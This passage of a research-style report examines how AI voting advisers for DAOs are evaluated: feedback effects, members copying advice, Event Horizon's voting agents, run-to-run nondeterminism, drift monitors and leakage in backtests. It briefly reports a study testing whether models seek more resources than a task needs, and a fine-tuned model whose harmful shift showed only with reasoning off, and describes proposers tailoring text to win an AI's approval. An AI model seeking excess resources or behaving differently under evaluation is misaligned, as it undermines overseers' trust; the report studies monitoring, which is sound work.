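Retrieval also can't find a standard that nobody has written down. If members have become wary of grants without saying so, only new votes will show it. PowerDAO would make about 15 decisions in three months, and only about five would be rejections if its past rate held.

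## Does the advice change the community that receives it?

The AI's advice may influence new votes, which is called a feedback effect. A member who would have rejected a grant might approve it because the AI recommended it. The vote then counts as a match, even though the recommendation differed from the member's own judgment.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's opening example, a bank charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the high rate makes a default more likely.

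Machine learning usually assumes that cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) instead, for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produced itself:

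θ_S minimizes E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Retraining a stable model on its own results therefore returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example also works for a DAO. Suppose members left to themselves approve 70% of upgrades and 30% of grants. An AI publishes a forecast of each approval rate, and for every 10 points the forecast is above or below 50%, the actual rate moves 2 points in the same direction from its original level. Forecasts of 70% and 30% then produce approval rates of 74% and 26%. Retrained on those votes, the AI forecasts 74% and 26%, which produces 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the rates settle at the stable point of 75% and 25%, where forecasts and votes match.

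The optimal forecast is more extreme, at about 83% and 17%. It produces votes of about 77% and 23%, so it is wrong by nearly 7 points. Its average squared error on individual votes is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because it pushes the community further from an even split, which makes each vote easier to predict. A developer who tunes an adviser to score well on live votes may therefore end up with one that gives exaggerated forecasts, whether or not the grants deserved funding.

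### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature, which must be above zero so that each round has a single best model. After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. In the DAO example, the gap between the upgrade forecast and 75% falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

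Retraining can fail when people react more strongly. For example, a forecast that a proposal will pass might prompt its opponents to vote and defeat it, while a forecast that it will fail might prompt its supporters to vote and pass it. An AI retrained after each vote would then switch between the two forecasts forever and be wrong every time.

DAOs break several of the theorem's conditions:

- Small changes in a model can have large effects. If an update lowers a proposal's score from 61 to 59 and a large delegate approves only scores of 60 or more, millions of tokens change sides.
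- The theorem assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Members, however, learn whether to trust an adviser, and the membership itself can change, as it did at Nouns.
- There may be several advisers. If half the members follow one AI and half another, an update to one changes the votes that both developers use to judge their products.
- The loss has to be smooth and strongly convex, which is not generally true of neural networks or of a score that counts only matches and misses.

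*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes part of the framework by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a DAO better because members see the model's recommendations, not its parameters.

A DAO that never retrains its model can still create the same loop through retrieval. The system that Capponi and colleagues built looks up past votes as evidence of what the community wants. If members had cast those votes with the system's help, that evidence would reflect its own earlier advice.

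### How copying raises the agreement rate

Let f be the share of decisions in which members simply copy the AI's recommendation, and a the agreement rate on the rest. Every copied decision is a match, so the live agreement rate is

A_live = f + (1 − f)a

GPT-4-mini agreed with about 67% of PowerDAO's past decisions. If members began to copy the model's advice on half of all new decisions and judged the rest as before, the agreement rate would rise to 83.5% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67) without any improvement in the advice.

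The same 83.5% could also come from an AI that nobody copies and that agrees with members 83.5% of the time, or from one that does no better than a coin toss and that members copy two thirds of the time. To distinguish these cases, the DAO has to make some decisions without the advice, for example by withholding it at random. If the agreement rate is 67% on those decisions and 83.5% on the others, then

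f = (0.835 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.5

This calculation assumes that members copy the AI on typical proposals. They might instead copy mostly on easy ones, where they would have agreed with it 90% of the time anyway. If half the proposals are easy, and members copy on all of those and no others, an overall agreement rate of 67% without advice implies a rate of only 44% on the harder half. The live rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44, or 72%, and the formula would put f at 15% although members copied half the time. The comparison does reliably measure how much the advice raised agreement.

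A backtest can't detect copying if all its votes took place before members had the AI, because f was zero. This applies to DAO-AI, which advised nobody on the 3,383 proposals in its test. Copying didn't distort its agreement rate, but the rate doesn't show how members would respond to the advice.

Votes cast after members start using an AI are also a biased test set for comparing it with newer models. Suppose PowerDAO had copied GPT-4-mini on a random half of its 102 decisions and later used all 102 to compare GPT-4-mini with GPT-5. GPT-4-mini's expected score would rise from 67% to 83%. GPT-5's would stay at 52% at best, because it disagreed with GPT-4-mini on at least 49 of the proposals. The gap would grow from 15 points to at least 31, and the DAO might keep the older model merely because members had followed its advice.

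### Members who defer to the advice

Shareholder voting is a similar case with human advisers. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises large investors on how to vote at company meetings. The law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that ISS recommendations were associated with sharp differences in results, on both shareholder and management proposals. Investors may have followed ISS, or both may have objected to the same pay packages and directors for the same reasons, so the association can't show how many votes ISS changed. It also concerns human analysts with an established reputation rather than an AI system. The turnout gains projected for KlimaDAO come from a simulation, so they are no better evidence of deference.

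Deference can make a group's decisions worse even if the adviser is more accurate than every member. In the earlier example, three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If all three copy an AI that is right 62% of the time, the majority is also right 62% of the time. Each voter has improved by 2 points, but the group has lost almost 3 because its members no longer correct one another's mistakes. An adviser that is right 70% of the time would still help them. The accuracy an adviser needs therefore depends on how many independent judgments it replaces, which may be very few in a DAO where two large delegates decide most votes.

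### Proposers who write for the AI

Proposers have a stronger motive than voters to learn how the AI works, since its recommendation may decide whether they get paid. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation, known as strategic classification, as a special case of performative prediction. Their model has three steps:

1. Draw a case with features x and true outcome y.
2. Let the person change x to whatever value gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the change.
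3. Show the model the changed features, but keep the original y.

In their simulation of loan applicants, the cost of a change grows with its square. The best response for someone who wants a high score is then

x′ = x + εw

where w is the weight the model puts on each feature and ε is larger when changes are cheaper. People change most what the model rewards most. Text is cheap to change, so ε may be large for grant requests, which is when retraining may fail to converge. A proposer who has access to the same AI can also submit draft after draft until it recommends approval.

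*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of this field, notes that work on performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions about how people respond, whereas other models start from what people want. The second approach may be more realistic for a DAO. If approval requires a score of 60, a proposer has good reason to add a paragraph to a draft that scores 59 but not to one that scores 85.

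In a hypothetical DAO, members would approve 50 of 100 grant requests. In a backtest, the AI recommends 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, so it agrees with the members 80% of the time. Proposers of weak requests then learn to add milestones and a section on risks, and the AI recommends 15 more of these requests. If members still judge the requests themselves, agreement drops to 65% and someone may notice. If they copy the AI on those 15, agreement returns to 80% and the DAO funds 15 more weak projects.

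Proposers could get such information from a service like Event Horizon, which is used at Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network for cheaper Ethereum transactions. Before a vote on lowering the quorum for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5%, Event Horizon published a report on how its members and their AI agents saw the proposal. Event Horizon reported that 178 of 191 supported it, listed the best arguments against it, and suggested changes such as an expiry date and regular reviews. A proposer could use such a report to improve a proposal or only to make it more appealing to the agents, and readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

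### Members who delegate votes to AI agents

Event Horizon is also a documented case of AI agents casting real votes. In September 2024, members of the Arbitrum DAO lent Event Horizon's public voting pool 7 million ARB, the DAO's token, for one year to give small holders a meaningful say. Anyone with a free pass could vote inside the pool, which then cast all its tokens according to the result.

Event Horizon (2024), in its running thread *Event Horizon Updates*, reported 10 to 15 voters per proposal for the first six months, although the project's original proposal had estimated a few thousand. The team concluded that members wanted influence but not the work of reading proposals, and in early 2025 it introduced AI agents. A member answered a few questions about priorities in under two minutes, and the agent then voted on every proposal unless the member told it otherwise. Within about two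 weeks, the pool had around 150 agents.

That increase isn't directly comparable with the earlier turnout, because a person had to act each time to vote, whereas an agent keeps voting until someone stops it. Event Horizon expected agents to keep voting indefinitely and said it would treat continued use as a sign that a member was satisfied. But Cardano's holders often kept representatives who had become inactive, so a member who keeps an agent may simply have lost interest, leaving it to vote on preferences from an old questionnaire.

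The agents also reduced the influence of people who already took part. With 15 voters, each voter accounted for about 467,000 of the pool's 7 million ARB. After the agents arrived, each voter accounted for about 43,000, according to Event Horizon.

On one grant programme, 79 of the pool's 96 votes were in favour and 17 against, and a handful of the votes against followed direct instructions. The pool votes as a block, so it would have switched sides if 32 of the 79 votes in favour had changed. If many agents ran on the same LLM, a single change to that service could change that many votes, and with the original loan, all 7 million tokens would switch sides at once.

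Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing their owners with 95% accuracy would be better than ten people voting for themselves, but it assumed the 95% figure and did not measure it. Some users told the company that their agents didn't understand them well and needed overly specific instructions. Event Horizon planned to ask members after votes whether their agents had represented them. Asking members how they would vote before they see the agent's choice and reasons would be a better test, because the agent's explanation could persuade them.

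After one person apparently used several accounts to influence a vote, Event Horizon routed all voting through the agents, began tracking internet addresses and gave itself the power to freeze suspicious groups of agents. It acknowledged that these changes made the pool more centralized. It also offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. Abstaining would limit the agents' influence, but the remaining votes would be mostly easy cases, so an agreement rate based on them would overstate the quality of the agents' judgment.

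L2BEAT, a research group that had voted for the original loan, objected that the DAO had never approved the switch to agents. At the time, the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate. In a Snapshot vote from 29 May to 5 June 2025, members chose between leaving the loan unchanged, reducing it to 100,000 ARB and ending it. The reduction won the most votes, and according to an update to the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, 6.9 million ARB went back to the treasury.

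The pool kept voting, but with less power. Goverland, an app that lists DAO votes, shows that the pool voted 317 to 64 that autumn in favour of transferring 8,500 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from the treasury. In October, the pool voted 229 to 123, with 32 abstentions, for a proposal on council pay. It also listed a council election that ran from 27 November to 4 December. These tallies count votes inside the pool and don't separate agents' decisions from direct instructions.

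Later accounts have overstated what the agents did. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, an essay from 2026, credits more than 200 agents with processing over $204 million in votes. Event Horizon had reported that figure in October 2024, before it had any agents. The figure is also a running total that counts the same tokens again at every vote. At Event Horizon's rate of about $500 per 1,000 ARB, a pool of 7 million ARB is worth $3.5 million but adds $35 million to the total over ten votes. Event Horizon's *Metrics* page gives a later total of more than $500 million across eight DAOs, again without a separate figure for agents.

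Other projects had made less progress. According to the same essay, the blockchain project NEAR planned to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually an AI chief executive. It launched its new voting system in late 2025, but the launch isn't evidence that AI delegates have voted there. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed personal voting agents. The governance service x23.ai, which summarized proposals for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025.

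Agents' direct effect on results is easier to measure than copying, because their votes are on record and can be left out of a recount, like those of the members who left Nouns. If a proposal has 48 million tokens in favour and 50 million against, and the pool then adds 7 million in favour, the agents have helped create the outcome that an evaluator might use to score them. A pool of 100,000 tokens couldn't have changed the result. A recount misses indirect effects, such as members who follow the pool's visible vote or stay home because they expect it to win. It also needs to include a new quorum check, since the pool's tokens count towards the quorum.

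### When useful advice looks wrong

Acting on a model's advice can also make an accurate model appear inaccurate. For example, a hospital model might correctly give each of 100 patients a 40% risk of serious deterioration without early treatment. If staff treat them all and the treatment halves the risk, 20 deteriorate instead of 40. An evaluator who compares the forecast with the outcome would conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the hospital retrained the model on these patients, it would predict a 20% risk for similar patients. Staff might then stop treating them early, and 40 in every 100 would deteriorate.

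Errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose another model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of survival, although half would survive with intensive care. If doctors withhold that care because of the forecast and 90 patients die, the model will look perfectly calibrated in the records.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) deals with this by adding a variable for whether the system is in use. Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models only with one another, so their framework can't define the effect of deploying a system versus not deploying one. With a no-deployment condition, an evaluator can ask what would have happened to the same kind of patient without the model. The 40% forecast is correct for that case. Staff need this forecast when they decide whom to treat, even though it doesn't minimize performative risk, because it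 overestimates how many treated patients will deteriorate.

A DAO can make the same mistake. If an AI recommends rejecting a borrower-protection tool because of a security flaw, and the developer fixes the flaw before the vote, members will probably approve the tool. The AI's recommendation then counts as a miss, even though its warning was useful.

### If influence is the purpose

A defender of decision support could reply that it is meant to change decisions. If members copied the AI because its advice revealed a hidden drawback, the higher agreement rate is a sign of success, and an adviser that never changed a vote would be a waste of money.

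The reply is right that influence is not a fault in itself, but the agreement rate can't show whether the influence was good. Suppose an AI advises members on 200 yes-or-no decisions. It would have agreed with their unaided choices on 67% of them, and members copy its advice on half. The advice changes 33 of the 100 copied decisions. If 24 of those changes are improvements and 9 are mistakes, the share of good decisions rises by 7.5 percentage points; if those numbers are reversed, it falls by the same amount. The live agreement rate is 83.5% in both cases.

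The relevant test is therefore whether decisions made with advice turn out better than comparable decisions made without it. For grants, the DAO could check whether funded projects delivered what they promised and what they returned to the treasury. For security upgrades, it could count losses and emergency reversals. These results take months to arrive, and rejected projects usually produce none. A panel that judges proposals without knowing the AI's recommendation or the vote could provide an earlier measure, though its members would have to avoid using the same AI.

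## How can a real change be told from random variation?

A drop in an AI's agreement rate from 67% to 60% may mean that the service has changed, that the community has changed, or that members have stopped following the advice. It may also be chance. PowerDAO makes about 15 decisions in three months, so one decision going the other way moves its quarterly rate by almost 7 points.

### Why identical requests get different answers

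Sampling is the best-known source of run-to-run variation. Setting the temperature to zero should remove it, because the service then always picks the token with the highest score. Answers still vary in practice because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. If two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the service picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

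According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order usually changes because of batching. A service processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. A DAO's request can therefore get a different answer because of other customers' traffic. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also cites research in which the type and number of chips, and the precision of the stored numbers, changed models' answers and accuracy at temperature zero.

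Software can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that such software gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights. The first version cut the number of requests the computers could handle by about 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Longer responses were less stable, and the wording varied much more than the chosen options. On a simple navigation task, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but used exactly the same words for only 46%.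 On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for only half the questions.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes may not apply to current ones. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because they reached all five models through services they didn't control. When they ran one of them, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its answers were identical every time.

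A smaller study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), tested gpt-4o-mini, which DAO-AI uses, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For each prompt, Nicholson divided the number of different answers by the number of runs (20 or 30). At temperature zero, this ratio averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. Small changes to the prompt's wording raised the averages to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, both models gave a new answer on nearly every run.

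Nicholson counted any difference in wording as a different answer, so these figures don't show how often a recommendation would change. Nicholson also describes the Llama model inconsistently. Llama's figure of 0.09 is slightly above the minimum of 0.03 to 0.05 for identical answers, even though the model ran on a single machine with one request at a time. This is hard to reconcile with the identical answers Atil and colleagues got from a similar model.

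### Comparing an unchanged model with itself

A null test measures how large an apparent change can be when nothing has changed. An evaluator runs the same cases through the same model twice and compares the results. Suppose two runs of PowerDAO's 102 proposals on one afternoon give different recommendations on four of them. If a run a month later differs from the first on five, there is little reason to think the service has changed, but a difference on 20 would be a reason to think so.

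Kaplan measured random variation as part of a method for detecting changes in models' behaviour, such as whether they seek more resources than a task requires. He tested each of 40 configurations of two open models twice on 180 prompts about self-interest. The two results for the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

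Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time, using a 5% false-alarm rate:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. The factor of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detection. In the comparisons he lists, the minimum detectable difference was 2.5 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. An evaluation could therefore miss a 10-point shift on the harmful requests and report "no change". Halving the minimum requires four times as many questions. A better scoring model would have helped much less, because the scoring caused only 2% to 16% of the variation.

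A null test can underestimate ordinary variation if both runs take place under the same conditions. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different servers, the results varied by up to about 3 points. An evaluator should therefore spread the repeated runs over different hours. The evaluator should also keep the prompts identical, because Vasilyev's ratings varied more when he shuffled the list of actions.

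The result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was only 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice (interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher). With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A DAO that tests its adviser with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money would miss such a change.

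### How many votes it takes

Suppose a DAO wants to detect a fall in agreement from 67% to 57% by comparing the votes of two separate periods. With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the number of votes it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.67 and p₂ = 0.57, this is

n = 7.85 × (0.221 + 0.245) / 0.01 ≈ 366

PowerDAO would need about six years to collect 366 votes, and two such periods to make a comparison. If it compared one year with the next, at about 60 votes a year, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 points or more. Live votes alone therefore can't give a small DAO timely warning of a moderate decline.

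An evaluator needs far fewer cases to test for a change in the service, because they can run the old proposals through it again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that comparing two models on the same questions reduces random error if both tend to get the same questions right or wrong. Question difficulty then largely cancels out, and the comparison depends only on the answers that changed.

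For example, a model might match 68 of PowerDAO's 102 decisions before an update and 58 after it, having changed 14 recommendations, which lost 12 matches and gained 2. If the two scores came from different sets of 102 proposals, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Because both scores come from the same proposals, an evaluator can instead apply McNemar's test to the 14 changes. If each change were equally likely to lose or gain a match, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time.

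The number of cases needed depends on ψ, the share of cases on which exactly one of the two versions matches the DAO's decision. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a formula for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. With δ for the change in agreement, and the same error rates as before, it becomes

n = [1.96ψ + 0.84 √(ψ² − δ²(3 + ψ)/4)]² / (ψδ²)

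For yes-or-no votes, ψ is the share of recommendations that changed. If 14% changed, an evaluator needs about 96 proposals to detect a 10-point fall, so PowerDAO's 102 are enough. If 20% changed, the evaluator needs about 147. If the matches of the old and new versions overlap no more than chance would predict, ψ is 48% and the evaluator needs about 369 proposals, so the advantage disappears.

Run-to-run variation makes ψ larger by adding changes in both directions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more error than the choice of questions. An evaluator can reduce this variation by asking about each proposal several times and averaging the answers. This is usually cheap. Parikh's question-and-answer tests cost a median of three cents per model, though full proposals are longer and would cost more.

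Similar cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If 20 of the 102 proposals were near-identical requests from one grant round, an update that changed the advice on one would probably change it on all 20. Kaplan handles this by treating all rewordings of a question as one unit. A DAO could group related proposals in the same way.

### Checking after every vote

The calculation for 366 votes assumes that the DAO tests once, after collecting them all. A team with a dashboard is more likely to check after every vote. Each check is another chance for a random dip to look significant. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeated checks of the same record reuse earlier votes, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing.

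Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms for LLMs that score other systems' answers. One procedure, which Li calls the industry default, compared the latest scores with a baseline after every new observation, at the 5% significance level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing in those runs had changed.

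A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for continuous checking. After each vote, it updates a running sum of the evidence for a particular change, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) uses one to monitor hospitals, where each patient either has a complication or doesn't. For a DAO, the equivalent of a complication is a vote on which the AI and the members disagree.

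Suppose the DAO wants to know whether the disagreement rate has risen from 0.33 to 0.50. A disagreement is more likely under the higher rate, by a factor of 0.50/0.33. An agreement is less likely, by a factor of 0.50/0.67. The natural logarithms of these ratios turn multiplication into addition:

disagreement: ln(0.50 / 0.33) = +0.42

agreement: ln(0.50 / 0.67) = −0.29

The chart adds the value W for each vote to the previous sum but never lets the sum fall below zero:

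Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Without that floor, a long run of agreement would push the sum far below zero, and when a decline came later, the sum would first have to climb back to zero. The following sequence of votes is invented.

| Vote | AI and DAO | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | Disagree | +0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Agree | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Agree | −0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | Disagree | +0.42 | 0.42 |
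| 6 | Disagree | +0.42 | 0.84 |
| 7 | Agree | −0.29 | 0.55 |
| 8 | Disagree | +0.42 | 0.97 |
| 9 | Disagree | +0.42 | 1.39 |
| 10 | Disagree | +0.42 | 1.81 |
| 11 | Agree | −0.29 | 1.52 |
| 12 | Disagree | +0.42 | 1.94 |

Whether this should trigger an alarm depends on the limit. With a limit of 1.9, the alarm sounds at vote 12. A standard approximation suggests that this limit would detect a real rise to 0.50 after about 22 votes on average, but would raise a false alarm roughly every 100 votes. With a limit of 4, false alarms would come only about every 1,200 votes, or 20 years at PowerDAO, but detection would take about 55 votes, or 11 months. If the disagreement rate rose only to 0.43, the 10-point fall in agreement from the earlier calculation, detection with the same limit would take about 120 votes, or two years.

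That is still much faster than collecting 366 votes per period, partly because the chart treats the old disagreement rate as known. PowerDAO's 102 votes don't establish it that precisely. They are also consistent with a true rate of 0.40, at which the chart would raise a false alarm about every 200 votes.

Hubig and colleagues choose the limit by simulation. They generate many sequences with no change, record the highest sum in each, and set the limit so that only a small share of the sequences, such as 5%, reach it. They then simulated hospitals with 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year whose results had worsened. Most of the charts had a low chance of detecting the decline within the year, and the smallest hospitals usually had no alarm. PowerDAO, with about 60 votes a year, falls between the two larger sizes.

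### Tests that stay valid however often one checks

A well-chosen CUSUM limit makes false alarms less frequent, but if the chart runs long enough, one is practically certain. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of any false alarm, for example to 5%, however long it runs. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes such a monitor for models that forecast probabilities.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the disagreement rate has risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Each disagreement multiplies the gambler's money by 0.50/0.33 = 1.52, and each agreement by 0.50/0.67 = 0.75. If the rate is still 0.33, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

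0.33 × (0.50/0.33) + 0.67 × (0.50/0.67) = 1

Someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum (Ville's inequality). The DAO can therefore check after every vote and raise the alarm at $20. After the 12 invented votes, the gambler would have about $4.20.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the average time to detection is approximately the logarithm of the target divided by the average gain in the logarithm per vote. If the rate rises to 0.50 at the start, that is ln(20) / 0.061, or about 49 votes. If it rises only after a year of 60 normal votes, the gambler has usually lost most of the money by then, so detection takes about 106 votes from the change, or 21 months. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its sum can't fall below zero, but that floor is also why it has no lifetime guarantee.

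Li tested both approaches on a real change of model. A Google model scored a fixed set of 200 answers that people had already rated, and Li then replaced it with a slightly more lenient one. On the first dataset, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs and gave false alarms in 3% of the runs without a change. For a carefully calibrated relative of the CUSUM chart, both rates were 8%. On the second dataset, the betting test detected the change in 83% of runs and the CUSUM relative in 40%. Detection on the first dataset took a median of about 100 re-scored answers. A team that can send old cases to a model whenever it likes can collect that many quickly, but PowerDAO would need 20 months to collect about 100 new votes.

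The 5% guarantee fails when its assumptions are not met. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an anytime-valid monitor to decide when software should adjust its forecasts of things like weather, electricity use and traffic. The guarantee requires that, without a change, the order of the observations carries no information. On artificial data that met this condition, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, while the guarantee would allow alarms in about seven.

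Some of those real series may have contained genuine changes. But when Han and Qu ran the complete system 60 times on artificial data without any drift, the monitor still raised alarms in every run. The system responded by adjusting its forecasts, and in the worst case these adjustments made the errors much larger.

DAO votes probably violate the condition too. Similar grant requests arrive together, and one large holder may decide several votes in a row, so disagreements can cluster even when the underlying rate is constant. Han and Qu recommend testing the whole monitor on data that contains no change before relying on it. A DAO could replay its old votes in many random orders, and the monitor should rarely raise an alarm on them. If it raises one on the original order, either the agreement rate changed or the votes were clustered, and someone has to read the proposals to find out which.

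### Changed outputs, changed agreement and worse decisions

An alarm from any of these tests is evidence only about what that test measured. Log-probability tracking can show that a service's outputs have changed, and Vasilyev's tests can show that its judgments have changed, but neither shows whether the advice got better or worse.

The DAO's old votes are enough to test whether the agreement rate has changed if the suspected cause is a model update. If the community may have changed, the test requires new votes and the full calculation for two separate periods.

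Lower agreement doesn't mean worse decisions. In the example with 14 changed recommendations, some of the 12 lost matches may have been on grants that the DAO approved but that later failed. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* notes that a switch between two diagnostic tests can affect patients' health only where the results differ. Similarly, the update can affect PowerDAO's decisions only on those 14 proposals. If members follow the AI half the time, about seven decisions would change. Seven outcomes are too few to show that the DAO now decides worse, unless one of them is a disaster.

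A DAO could get more evidence by asking an LLM to score the quality of every decision, but the scoring model can change too. Li's fixed set of human-rated answers can reveal this, because any change in their scores must come from the scoring model. Li changed the scoring model's instructions to make it stricter, and in some runs the system being tested also got worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly reported a change in the scoring model in 110 of 120 runs, but in the other 10 it attributed the change only to the system. When both had changed, the method could identify the change in the scoring model but not whether the system had also got worse.

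## What would a longitudinal study or a live monitor have to do?

The agreement rates from PowerDAO, the eight large DAOs and KlimaDAO all come from backtests. In a backtest, the AI may have access to information that didn't exist when the vote opened, which can raise its score. If a DAO later tests the same AI on new votes, the score can fall because the AI no longer has that advantage, even if neither the AI nor the community has changed. A DAO that wants to track an AI over time therefore needs a starting score without this advantage.

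### How later information gets into a backtest

An LLM's training data may include reports of how past votes ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple model. Let H be the probability that the LLM would give from legitimate information alone, Y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and w the weight of whatever the LLM has retained about the outcome. Its forecast is then

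P = (1 − w)H + wY

Forecasts are scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If a model recovers a share w of the signal from leaked information, its squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)², so recovering half of the signal removes 75% of the squared error.

Suppose an LLM would honestly give a grant request a 70% chance of approval, but the DAO rejected the request. The Brier score is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast drops to 35% and the score to 0.12. The agreement rate can change too. If the software recommends approval whenever the forecast is above 50%, a w of 0.29 is enough to turn this miss into a match.

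In this model, leakage matters most for outcomes that were surprising and widely reported, so it matters more for a contested vote at a large DAO than for a routine one at PowerDAO. DAO-AI's low agreement on contested votes shows no obvious sign of leakage. But Capponi and colleagues didn't ask it to forecast the result, so it may have had information about the outcomes that didn't affect its answers.

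Evaluators often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, with gaps of up to 0.061. A model has more background knowledge about the months close to its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage.

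To measure leakage separately, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

The one clear sign of leakage among commercial models was that GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time shrank by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This probably overstates the effect per question, because in the Qwen experiment a similar change of 0.052 went with an average inflation of only 0.024. A separate test of five models found no significant leakage, though it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

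Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage.

The rest of the gap could be due to the later questions being harder. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 versus 0.21).

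An AI that searches the web can find the outcome it is supposed to predict. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches on 393 resolved questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. Some pages had new content under an old date, and some old articles appeared next to current headlines. On 93 questions where a page revealed the answer, an LLM's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks.

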